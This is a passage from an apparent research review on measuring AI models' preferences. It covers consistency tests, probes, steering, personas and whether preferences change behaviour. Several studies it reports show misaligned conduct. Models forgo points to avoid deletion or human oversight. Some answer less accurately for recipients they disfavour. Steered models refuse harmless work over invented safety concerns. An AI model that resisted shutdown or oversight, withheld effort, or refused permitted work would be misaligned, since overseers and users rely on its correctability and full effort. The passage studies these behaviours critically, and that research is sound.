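| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

The figures of 97 and 59.5 percent aren't directly comparable, because one mistake among seven steps breaks the order. If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of getting each of the six moves up a ladder right, it would keep the whole order about 83 percent of the time. Even allowing for this, the models followed the order much less reliably when they couldn't see it. A researcher who tested the method only by showing neighbouring steps side by side would therefore overestimate how well it works with a hidden scale.

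Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models' values are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues claimed. The share of orders kept is a poor measure of coherence, however, because a flat line also counts as keeping the order. A model that rejects all seven versions of an outcome in favour of the same statement passes without responding to the ladder at all. At least 22 percent of Opus 4.6's cases in the table kept the order without a significant trend. GPT-5.4 Nano broke the order far more often, but its choices also showed a trend more often.

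The measure is also strict in the other direction, since a single small dip counts as a failure. Most failures seem to have been small dips. Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest curve without reversals to each set of win rates, and these curves accounted for an average of 93 percent of the variation. For about 95 percent of the ladders, a step's position also helped predict held-out choices. So the models generally responded to the difference between better and worse outcomes, but one comparison statement was often not enough to recover the exact order of seven steps.

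The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0, so random variation probably explains few of the reversals. A more likely cause is that each step is worded differently, and the model responds to more in a sentence than the property that the ladder varies. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may look equivalent to a model.

They found that models kept the order more often for outcomes about life and species than for those about religion or personal freedom, and suggest that models have learned people's disagreements about religion and personal freedom. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the 100 ladders included four on life and species, three on personal freedom and only one on religion.

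A researcher should compare each item with many others and combine the results, as the Bradley–Terry model does. She can't test the method on problems ordered by difficulty, because Anthropic's models preferred harder problems only up to a point. She could instead write seven versions of one problem, from garbled to well written. Wang and colleagues found that models favour well-written questions, so a sound method should rank the clear versions first.

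### From strong preferences to weak ones

The evidence for measuring hidden preferences through task choices and recommendations comes from separate tests. The alphabetical control tested whether models could rank consistently, the cheese instructions tested whether stating a liking changes their choices, and *Open Character Training* tested whether trained traits affect later choices. None of these studies planted a single preference and then tried to recover it from both task choices and recommendations.

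The researcher's test with six branches of mathematics could do this if her colleague trained the model to prefer the branches in a set order. If the task prompt then recovered that order with a correlation of 0.89 and the recommendation prompt with only 0.54, the recommendations would have to be a less sensitive measure of the same preference, perhaps because the model was also guessing what the user would like. If both correlations were high, she would have better grounds for using either prompt.

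Planted preferences also tend to be strong, while the ones she wants to discover may be weak. In a rough example from Wang and colleagues, models' choices between questions showed the preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness that developers train into them, although the prompts mentioned neither. The method passed this test, but developers put a lot of effort into instilling these preferences, and a preference about difficulty could be much weaker.

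The number of choices she needs depends heavily on how strong the preference is. The table shows the approximate chance of a statistically significant result at the 5 percent level if every choice is independent.

| How often the model picks the hard problem | Lead in Elo points | 100 choices | 400 choices | 1,600 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 400 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 64% | 100 | 77% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
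| 55% | 35 | 13% | 48% | 98% |

A test with 100 choices would almost certainly detect the strongest of these preferences and probably miss the weakest. The real chances of detection are lower when the test repeats pairs, because repeated answers add less information than answers to new pairs.

A researcher can check the scoring on weaker preferences without training another model. Suppose the model with a planted preference picks the hard problem 95 percent of the time and the original model picks it 50 percent of the time. If she takes 11 percent of her data from the first model and 89 percent from the second, the hard problem will be the choice in about 55 percent of the combined data. She can then see how often her analysis detects this weaker preference.

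This doesn't test the prompts, because the planted preference was strong whenever the model used it to answer. To test them, her colleague could train several copies of the model on examples that favour hard problems 55, 65, 80 or 95 percent of the time. The examples should come from a different setting, such as choosing subjects for a newsletter, or the test would only show that the copies had learned to repeat their training. The colleague would also have to measure the strength of each copy's preference in that setting, since training may not reproduce the intended percentages exactly.

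If the method reliably detects the 65 percent preference but misses the 55 percent one, its detection limit lies somewhere between the two. A null result on an ordinary model would then be evidence against a preference of about 65 percent or more, but a weaker one could still exist.

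## Ruling out other causes of consistent choices

A method that recovers planted preferences can still mislead researchers when they use it on an ordinary model. Suppose the model chooses the harder problem in 70 percent of pairs, and does so again in a repeat test. Its choices are consistent, but it may be responding to something correlated with difficulty, or to something in the prompt, rather than to difficulty itself.

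### Surface features of the options

Models have consistent preferences even between options that hardly differ in any way that matters. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between numbers, baby names and fictional cities. Each kind had about 200 items, arranged in 200 pairs. The models saw each pair in both orders with each of 50 wordings of the question, so each model made 20,000 choices per kind. The researchers then checked 29 features of the options, including length, alphabetical order, popularity and sound.

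| Feature | How often the option with more of it won, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Larger number | 70–79% |
| Prime number | 60–73% |
| Name starts with a vowel | 60–76% |
| Name more popular for babies in 2020 | 65–75% |
| Name more popular for babies in 1960 | 34–42% |
| Name has more soft sounds, as in "bouba" | 53–62% |
| Name comes earlier in the alphabet | 50–59% |
| Longer name | 48–56% |

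Some features will seem to matter by chance, since any ranking of 200 names will put slightly more of some kinds near the top. To see how large this effect can be, Blumer and colleagues ranked the items at random, decided every pair by that ranking, and repeated this 25,000 times. They report three of these random rankings in detail. Names with softer sounds won 58 percent of the time in one of them, so the real figures of 53 to 62 percent are fairly weak evidence for the effect in the paper's title. The preference for larger numbers is much better supported, because larger numbers won only 41 to 55 percent of the time in the three random rankings.

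A researcher can run a similar check by randomly swapping the labels "hard" and "easy" within her pairs. If she has 40 pairs and the model always chooses the same way within a pair, the model's choice will be labeled "hard" in at least 70 percent of pairs about once in 120 random relabelings. A 70 percent preference for hard problems is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but it could still be caused by length or any other feature that goes with difficulty.

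To separate the effects of features that occur together, Blumer and colleagues first estimated all the effects at once. Then they built minimal pairs, whose members differ in one feature and are as similar as possible in the others. The estimates predicted the results of these new comparisons well, with correlations of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

Multiples of ten show why the second step is worthwhile. The five models chose them only 37 to 52 percent of the time in the original pairs, but 81 to 85 percent of the time in the minimal pairs. Unless one of these results is wrong, other features of the numbers had hidden a strong preference for multiples of ten.

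To check whether a model that seems to prefer difficult problems is responding to their length, a researcher could write a short and a long version of a problem with the same mathematics. If the model chooses the long version 65 percent of the time, length may account for much of the apparent preference for difficulty. These effects will often be smaller in choices between real tasks than in choices between names, because tasks differ in more important ways.

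The model can also introduce a feature by writing the options itself. Blumer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 city names. It wrote them in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, and ended with 18 towns from the video game *The Sims 4*. When it later compared the cities in pairs, it favoured some themes under nearly all 50 wordings of the question, including mythology, ancient cities and *The Sims 4*. It disfavoured medieval trades and chess. Random groupings of the same cities didn't produce such large differences.

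When a model writes a list and then ranks it, the themes it happened to write about can affect the ranking. But other features of the names, such as length, may explain some of the preference for certain themes. The models tended to avoid long city names, and the ancient cities include short names like Rome and Troy, while the medieval trades include longer ones like Blacksmith's Forge. The effect of a name's position in the list is less clear, because the paper describes a preference for earlier names in one passage and for later themes in another.

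### The wording and format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that some apparent preferences result from the test itself. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the answer scale and varied whether the model replied with a number or the words of the answer. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a cultural leaning.

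Models' judgments were also unstable in a less direct test, which used cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. In a separate case study, the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues didn't replicate when the answer options included indifference between the two outcomes.

Mahajan and colleagues later let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, and the models did so between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. But "depends" isn't the same as indifference, because a model may have a firm preference in each specific situation.

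The survey results are less damaging to rankings than to ratings, because if a new format raises every rating by the same amount, the order of the options stays the same. But changes in wording can also affect choices between two options. In three of Blumer and colleagues' five models, wording accounted for more of the variation in choices between numbers than the pair of numbers did.

Sometimes the reason for an unusual response was obvious. When asked which of two names it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically. But it also responded unusually to "Please identify your preferred option", even though that wording seems to match exactly what the researchers wanted to know.

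The "put first" wording also shows why consistency is poor evidence of a preference. Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that the fewest choices contradicted. The most consistent answers came from asking which number the model would put first, which it could answer by counting. Only 0.2 percent of those choices contradicted the best ranking, compared with about a third when the question was which number it personally fancied.

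However, Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that the choice of model influenced results more than the wording did. They had nine open models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and the most probable answers settled quickly with repeated sampling. Anthropic's rewordings of its task-choice prompt also left the ranking largely intact, except when the prompt asked for the most helpful task. Wording may matter less when the options contain more information than two numbers.

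A researcher can check from the start whether a model's choices depend on the wording of the prompt. *Style over Story* (2025), a study of models' preferences about narrative, used several types of instruction and shuffled its 200 story requirements between runs. To measure a preference about task difficulty, a researcher could write ten versions of the prompt and calculate the result for each. If the true rate is 70 percent regardless of wording, and each version gets 80 independent choices, most results should fall between 60 and 80 percent. If they range from 35 to 90 percent, the wording is changing the choices, and the average of 70 percent doesn't describe any one preference.

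### Mislabelled items

The researcher's result also depends on whether the problems she labels hard are in fact harder. Random labeling mistakes usually make a preference look weaker. If the model chooses the harder problem 70 percent of the time but the labels are swapped in a fifth of the pairs, she will record only 62 percent. Systematic mistakes can make a preference appear where none exists. If the graders treat long problems as hard, a model that prefers long problems will seem to prefer hard ones.

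Wang and colleagues' analysis of question features shows how uncertain labels can be. The agreement of 0.57 between their 20 models is an average of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The models agreed most on obscenity and on whether a question belonged to a particular culture (both 0.82). They agreed less on whether an honest answer would be unwelcome (0.57), how much a good answer could help (0.42), and whether the question was ambiguous (0.30).

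High agreement can hide how few questions an effect is based on. The models labelled 94 percent of questions as not obscene at all, so the study's largest effect, the aversion to obscene questions, is based on a small share of the questions.

In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues explained each model's choices using that model's own labels. They repeated the analysis using the most common label for each question, and the two sets of effects correlated at 0.64. Models still favoured helpful questions and avoided obscene, risky and uncomfortable ones, but the sizes of the effects changed, with some of the largest changes for obscenity and uncomfortable truth. The direction of the uncomfortable truth effect is therefore much more certain than its estimated size of −310 Elo points.

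Wang and colleagues think the differences strengthen their case, because a model avoids the questions it labels uncomfortable even when other models label them differently. That would make sense if the label captures the model's reason for avoiding the question. But a model that is disinclined to answer a question for some other reason may be more likely to label it uncomfortable, and its labels would then exaggerate the effect.

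The researcher can avoid this circularity by using only the other 19 models' labels. But models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes, so human graders would be a better check. She can also repeat the analysis with only the questions on which nearly all the graders agree. If the effect grows, random labelling errors probably weakened it in the original analysis, although clear-cut cases may also provoke stronger reactions.

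### Trained refusal

A model may choose to write a recipe over instructions for bribery only because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. In a forced choice, picking the other option is a way to refuse. This tendency still counts as a preference here, but it doesn't show how the model ranks the tasks it is willing to do.

Refusals can also distort the scores. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report on the research in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that GPT-OSS-120B refused about 35 percent of the time on harmful requests and 34 percent on security and legal topics. A researcher who discards these refusals loses information mainly about the tasks the model is least willing to do, but one who counts them as choices records preferences the model didn't show.

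Recalculating the scores without the harmful tasks shows whether those tasks affect how the rest are ranked. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tested this on Gemma-3-27B by leaving out a collection of harmful requests that made up a tenth of the tasks. The remaining tasks' new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.99, compared with 0.93 when a collection of ordinary instructions was left out instead. The preferences among the other tasks therefore didn't depend much on the harmful requests, though some of the remaining collections also contained risky material.

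Wang and colleagues similarly removed 1,864 of their 40,000 questions because a model had flagged them as harmful. This makes outright refusal a less likely explanation for their results. But training a model to avoid harmful questions could also make it avoid merely awkward ones, so the aversion to uncomfortable truths may still be a side effect of safety training.

A researcher can test for refusal directly by giving the model each task on its own several times, then comparing only the tasks it always agrees to do. If the model still prefers some kinds of task to others, refusal can't be the whole explanation.

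### Evidence from inside the model

All of these checks change the options, the prompt or the labels. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* instead looks for a record of the preference in the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it reads. The researchers used a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

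predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The researchers calculated preference scores from the model's choices between pairs of tasks. They then gave the model one task at a time, recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, and found the weights that best reproduced the scores of 4,000 tasks. They tested the probe on other tasks, using scores from a separate set of choices.

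The probe's predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The activations therefore contained a lot of information about how often the model would choose a task, even though it read each task alone.

A probe could make good predictions without detecting anything like a preference. If the model likes mathematics, for example, a probe that only recognises mathematics will do well. To check for this, the researchers trained probes on 13 topics and tested them on a fourteenth, and the correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. This probe did worse for both models, especially on new topics.

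The size of the gap depends on the encoder. In the early report, a smaller encoder had a correlation of only 0.35 on new topics, which probably exaggerated the advantage of the model's own activations. In the same report, a probe trained on the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, predicted the assistant's scores on new topics with a correlation of 0.63. Much of the information that predicts the assistant's preferences therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, and it may describe the tasks rather than the model's evaluation of them.

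A better test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. One experiment did this with a persona named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. It paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless counterpart and applied the probe after an answer that fulfilled the request. On average, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower under the default assistant persona but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's probe scored the harmful versions lower under both personas, by 3.23 and 1.01.

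This reversal is good evidence that Gemma's activations track something beyond the content of the task. But it occurred only in Gemma, when the researchers applied the probe after the answer. The gap narrowed without reversing in Qwen, and in Gemma when they applied the probe after the request. The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones in both models, though the researchers had trained it only on task choices. It may therefore detect a general sense of good and bad that includes preferences between tasks.

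### Steering the choice

Predicting a choice from activations doesn't show that the activations cause it. To test whether they do, the researchers used the probe's weights as a direction, a pattern of changes they could add to the activations. In a method called steering, they added this direction while Gemma read one task and subtracted it while Gemma read the other.

At full steering strength, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1 percent of the time. Steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers set the maximum strength after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that steering strongly changes the choice.

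The direction does more than control refusal. In a separate test, adding it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, and subtracting it made Gemma refuse harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. But when the researchers added the direction during open conversation, Gemma sometimes turned down work as beneath it, which shouldn't happen if the direction only suppressed refusals.

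Other results limit what steering can show about ordinary choices. When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, its choices stayed the same for 98 to 99 percent of pairs. Gemma therefore doesn't need the direction to choose, even though steering along it can change a choice, probably because the model also carries the same information in other directions. Steering barely worked in Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, it shifted Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering shifted them by at most 17 points. The probe nevertheless predicted Qwen's scores better than Gemma's, so a probe can evidently be accurate without giving researchers control over the choice.

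### Whose preference is it?

Persona prompts can change a model's preferences so much that it is unclear what the preferences belong to. Across the full set of tasks, the evil persona's scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. Yet when the assistant's probe was applied to activations recorded under the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with that persona's scores. If the probe had only detected what the assistant likes, this correlation should have been negative too.

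This suggests that the two personas partly share a way of representing preferences, even though their preferences differ. The correlation of 0.24 is modest, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in scores. But in all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian, one persona's probe predicted the other's scores better than the first persona's own scores did. Steering with the assistant's direction also worked under all six other personas. It could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks, so the direction doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

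The evidence is mixed for personas that come from training instead of a prompt. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained by Maiya and colleagues, the original model's probe again predicted the characters' preferences better than that model's own scores did. But when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes hardly transferred between the sadist and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. The two tests used different models and training methods, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

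One view is that the preferences belong to the model itself, a single agent that plays every persona. Shared representations are consistent with this view but don't establish it, because different personas could use the same representations without sharing any aims. The researchers looked for a common set of preferences behind the personas and found that each probe's errors leaned toward the persona it was trained on, and not especially toward the assistant. This is evidence against the idea that the assistant underlies every persona. It is weaker evidence against a hidden agent whose preferences resemble none of the seven personas' preferences.

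Another view, which the researchers lean toward when they discuss AI welfare, is that the preferences belong to the persona. They argue that something whose welfare matters probably needs broadly consistent preferences, and that a persona is more likely to have these than a model that can be a helpful assistant in one conversation and Damien Kross in the next. But changing a single sentence of a persona's description can change its preferences too, so it is hard to say where one persona ends and another begins.

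The preferences may also belong only to a character the model represents. The early report suggests that a base model may learn to represent what its current role values, much as a novelist keeps track of what a villain wants without wanting it too. The choices would then be real and predictable, but they wouldn't show that anyone holds those preferences. For some tests, a simpler possible explanation is that the answers come from the format of the question, as Khan and colleagues argue about cultural surveys.

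A researcher can measure a tendency to choose certain tasks without settling whether it belongs to the model or to the persona, but she has to report the conditions under which she found it. Gemma's scores with no persona prompt correlated at 0.975 with its scores with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so a result without a persona prompt is best described as the assistant's. Suppose the assistant chooses the harder of two problems about 70 percent of the time. The researcher could repeat the test with personas whose descriptions don't mention effort or challenge, such as a gardener, a sailor and a retired judge. If they all choose the harder problem at about the same rate, she has some reason to attribute the preference to the model. If the rate falls to 50 percent for the gardener, she has measured a preference of the assistant persona.

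## Checking whether the scores predict other behaviour

Suppose the researcher has ruled out length, wording and refusal as explanations, and her model still tends to pick the harder problem. She doesn't yet know whether this preference affects what the model does when it isn't offered a choice. To find out, she measures the preference in one set of conversations and looks for its effects in another, where the prompt doesn't ask the model to act on it.

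Slama and colleagues note that most comparable studies measured preferences and behaviour in the same session, so the models' earlier answers could have influenced their later behaviour.

A preference could affect the model's later choices, the quality of its work, or what it will give up to get its preferred option. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, a model might pick hard problems whenever it can but solve easy ones just as carefully, or it might pick hard problems only when it gives up nothing by doing so.

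### Later choices in medical cases

Later choices should be the easiest of these to predict, since they most resemble the choices used to measure the preference. Yamin and colleagues tested such predictions with their clinical cases, which covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. They used Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, the last at two levels of reasoning. Their formulas give the expected cost of each decision, where p is the model's own estimate of the probability that the patient is ill:

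Diagnosing the illness: (1 − p) · cost of a false alarm

Ruling it out: p · cost of a missed illness

Deferring: a fixed cost

For example, if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is bad enough to rule out, the model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability, p, is above 20 percent.

The costs that best explained a model's decisions (the fitted costs) implied the decision it made in 61 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. The costs that models reported when asked implied it in only 24 to 60 percent. But this comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. For Llama, the fitted costs did less than 1 percentage point better than the costs it reported for specific cases.

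Predicting the effect of a new instruction was a harder test. The researchers told the models to use particular costs, then used the originally fitted costs to predict how much the models' decisions would improve when judged by the instructed ones. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about 31 percent of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs fitted to the new decisions. This second calculation requires already knowing the decisions, so it isn't a forecast, but it suggests that many of the errors arose because the models only partly adopted the costs they were given.

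The predictions failed when the researchers instead told the models the true probability of illness. Predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. The extra number had changed the models' preferences as well as their beliefs, and they behaved as if deferring had become less desirable. A preference inferred from one prompt may therefore not hold for the same decision when the prompt includes one more fact.

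### Accuracy when someone else benefits

To test the quality of a model's work, Slama and colleagues kept the task the same and changed who would benefit. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user said they were in a competition and, if they answered correctly, would give the $1,000 prize to a named recipient. The 72 recipients came from the donation study, and the models had already ranked them in separate conversations.

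The table shows how each model's accuracy correlated with its preference for the recipient. The larger set had 9,427 questions and the smaller one 3,270.

| Model | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| E | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Models B and C were significantly more accurate when a preferred recipient would benefit. Model D was less accurate in these cases, although its result on the larger set missed the preregistered significance threshold. The other two models showed no significant relationship. The team had decided in advance to count a positive link in two of the five models as weak evidence that the effect generalises.

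The effects were also very small. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred. That is about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427, or one more for roughly every 150 questions. The correlation could still be as high as 0.64 because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. Each recipient's accuracy was an average over thousands of questions, so even tiny differences in the model's accuracy could closely follow its preferences.

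The names themselves could also affect accuracy, for instance if a controversial recipient distracts the model from the passage. Model D's opposite result makes it unlikely that the names affect every model in the same way, but models may respond to the same name differently. The researchers could check whether Model C's accuracy follows its own ranking more closely than another model's ranking.

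The models' refusals on these questions followed a similar pattern. When the team stopped requiring replies to begin with a statement of compliance, Model C needed more attempts to answer for recipients it had ranked low, and Model D needed more for those it had ranked high. Model C was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating if it had ranked the recipient low, although the competition was the same for every recipient.

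The team then tried longer tasks that required tools such as a command line and web search. They used 53 problems from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 of the easier challenges from Cybench, a cybersecurity test. For each model, they named only its five most and five least preferred recipients and ran every combination of task and recipient five times. None of the models did significantly better for preferred recipients.

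This null result is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They had 2,650 runs per model on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. If about half the runs succeeded and each was independent, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points on GAIA, or 10 on Cybench. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as Model C's on BoolQ.

### Rewards that a model ranks highly

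Reading questions leave little room for extra effort, since an answer is either right or wrong. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman used tasks where the quality of a model's work can vary by degree. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English.

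The outcomes that the sponsor would fund came from each model's own ranking. The two prompts were identical except that one used an outcome from the top third of a category and the other used one from the bottom third of the same category. Most outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as 1,000 people of a given religion or 60 giant pandas, and the rest were political policies.

Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, and the majority decided. The researchers used the same procedure for several control prompts. The table gives the average share of decided comparisons that the first version won.

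| First version | Second version | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Added appeal to make the greatest effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Model described as "world-class" at the task | Model described as "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The judges could recognise better work, since they usually preferred the version written after the appeal to try harder. They chose that version 84 percent of the time for essays, the largest effect, and 62 percent of the time for translations, the smallest. Essays written after the appeal were about 17 words longer and used more unusual words. A preferred outcome caused no such changes that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested.

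The main result had a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so a small benefit is still possible. These percentages exclude ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. Counting ties, work done for a preferred outcome would win only about 3 more comparisons in every 100 than work done for a low-ranked one, even at the top of the interval.

The win rate didn't rise steadily as the gap between the two outcomes grew, but it was highest, at 57.3 percent, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. A strong preference might have an effect that a weak one doesn't, but the result could also be due to chance or to the policies. The models' lowest-ranked policies included a total ban on abortion, and a model may write worse when it considers an outcome harmful, as it did in the control. Repeating the test on only the largest gaps, with lives saved and policies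 analysed separately, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they solved 57.7 percent of problems when promised a highly ranked outcome, 59.5 percent when promised a low-ranked one and 57.3 percent when promised nothing.

Nahum and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion by comparing different tasks. Models' ratings of their motivation correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of their work, as judged by another language model. But a model may give low ratings to tasks it does badly. Counting to a billion would get low scores for both motivation and completion, even if low motivation didn't cause the failure. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by changing only the outcome.

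Nahum and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the task the same. Calling a task meaningless or futile lowered the quality of the work, while encouragement, threats and promises of money had mixed effects. The futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. Its effect, like that of the appeal for more effort, shows that models adjust their work when told to, but not that they do so because of their own preferences.

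### Giving up points to avoid a cost

How much a model will pay for something is informative only if the model loses something by paying. The coins that Claude models spent to enter rooms had no other use. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) instead used points that the model had been told to maximise. In each game, the model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that number of points.

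In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a different penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The prompt rated the penalty or reward from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran each version 50 times at every rating. A model that consistently disliked shutdown, for example, should take the 3 points only when the shutdown is short.

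Eight models and six versions made 48 combinations. The grade had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of them, but the researchers classified only five as showing a coherent trade-off. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none.

Three of the five coherent cases involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points when there was no risk of deletion and gave them up at every higher grade of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only once the risk reached 5 out of 10. But Opus 4.1 gave up no points to avoid even the longest shutdown imaginable, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for continuing to run.

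The count of five is probably too low, because the rules required the choices to change steadily in one direction. When the penalty was restricted capabilities, Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the 3 points to never taking them, but the researchers classified this as weak because the change wasn't steady. With 50 answers at each grade, a small reversal can happen by chance. They classified only Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities as a smooth trade-off, but the prompt for that penalty mistakenly defined its scale in terms of shutdown.

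A model might also avoid shutdown only because it would miss the points offered in later rounds. To test this, the researchers told the models they were playing the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, and GPT-4o began avoiding oversight at a lower grade than before, so the prospect of future points doesn't explain those results.

Mikaelson and colleagues treat GPT-5 as partial support for the explanation, because restricted capabilities no longer had a significant effect on its choices in the final round. But the size of the effect changed little, from −0.20 to −0.16 on the scale of the fitted curve. The researchers collected only 10 answers per grade instead of 50, which is enough to account for the loss of significance.

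The game has two more serious weaknesses. The prompt gave the model the goal of maximising points, so a model that always chose 3 may have just been following instructions. Also, no model lost computing power or was deleted as a result of its answer. The choices were therefore stated preferences about imagined penalties, and they don't show what a model would give up to avoid real ones.

### Reading a null result

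A null result can mean that a preference doesn't motivate the model, and Zhou and Ackerman interpret theirs this way. They argue that rankings obtained from paired choices are not the kind of desires that drive animal behaviour, so a disturbing ranking is not necessarily a safety concern. Their results support this for the outcomes and writing tasks they tested, but don't rule out effects on other behaviour, such as the advice a model gives or the jobs it accepts.

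Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why a preference might have little effect on a model's work. Training the model to be helpful may push it to do every task well, which would outweigh the preference. Or the preference may be only a learned association, enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to affect anything else. If helpfulness training is responsible, preferences should have larger effects in versions of the model with less of that training. Which explanation is right matters for safety, because a preference that training suppresses could reappear in situations the training didn't cover.

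Another possibility is that the model didn't believe the promise. A language model has little reason to think that a sponsor will save 1,000 lives because of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. This is some evidence against the explanation, because it shows that the models weren't ignoring the outcome. But a model trained to avoid helping with harm may react to a harmful sentence whether or not it believes it, so the result doesn't show that the models believed the promises of good outcomes.

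A researcher could avoid this problem by promising something she can deliver. She might tell the model that its next task will be a geometry problem, which it usually chooses, if its translation passes a check, and a list of words to sort if it fails. After a few rounds, the conversation would show that she keeps her promises. She would also need a second group of conversations with the rewards reversed, to check whether any improvement came from the preference rather than from practice.

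The model may also already be performing as well as it can. The appeal for more effort rules this out for most of the writing tasks, but the programming test and the longer tasks had no successful control of this kind. On the smaller BoolQ question set, Models B and C were more accurate when the prompt named a recipient, so they had at least a little room to improve.

Finally, choice and effort may be separate dispositions. A forced choice makes the model favour one option, while its training rewards good work on whatever task it receives. A model could therefore have a real preference for hard problems and still put the same effort into easy ones. Its scores would then predict which task it picks from a list, but not how well it does an assigned task. If the preference had no influence outside the original test, the scores should also fail to predict choices in a different setting. Measuring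 both later choices and work quality in the same models would help separate these explanations.

Wang and colleagues warn that models may work less hard on tasks they don't prefer, and cite Slama and colleagues in support. But neither Slama and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman tested this directly. Both teams varied who benefited from a task, not the task itself, and measured models' stated preferences about the world rather than the preferences models revealed by choosing tasks and doing them.

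The researcher could test Wang and colleagues' concern with a planted preference. Her colleague would train a copy of the model to choose geometry over algebra, using only examples of choices. The researcher would then assign equal numbers of geometry and algebra problems to both the copy and the original, with no choice offered, and compare their work. Comparing an ordinary model's work on preferred and other tasks wouldn't be enough, because the model may prefer what it is good at.

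Suppose the original solves 70 percent of both kinds, while the copy solves 71 percent of the geometry problems and 66 percent of the algebra problems. The copy's 5-point gap could mean it puts less effort into algebra, or the training damaged its algebra. To find out which, she gives the copy the algebra problems again and asks it to try hard. If it catches up with the original, it could do the algebra all along. She would need about 2,600 problems in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size, or fewer if both models solve the same problems.
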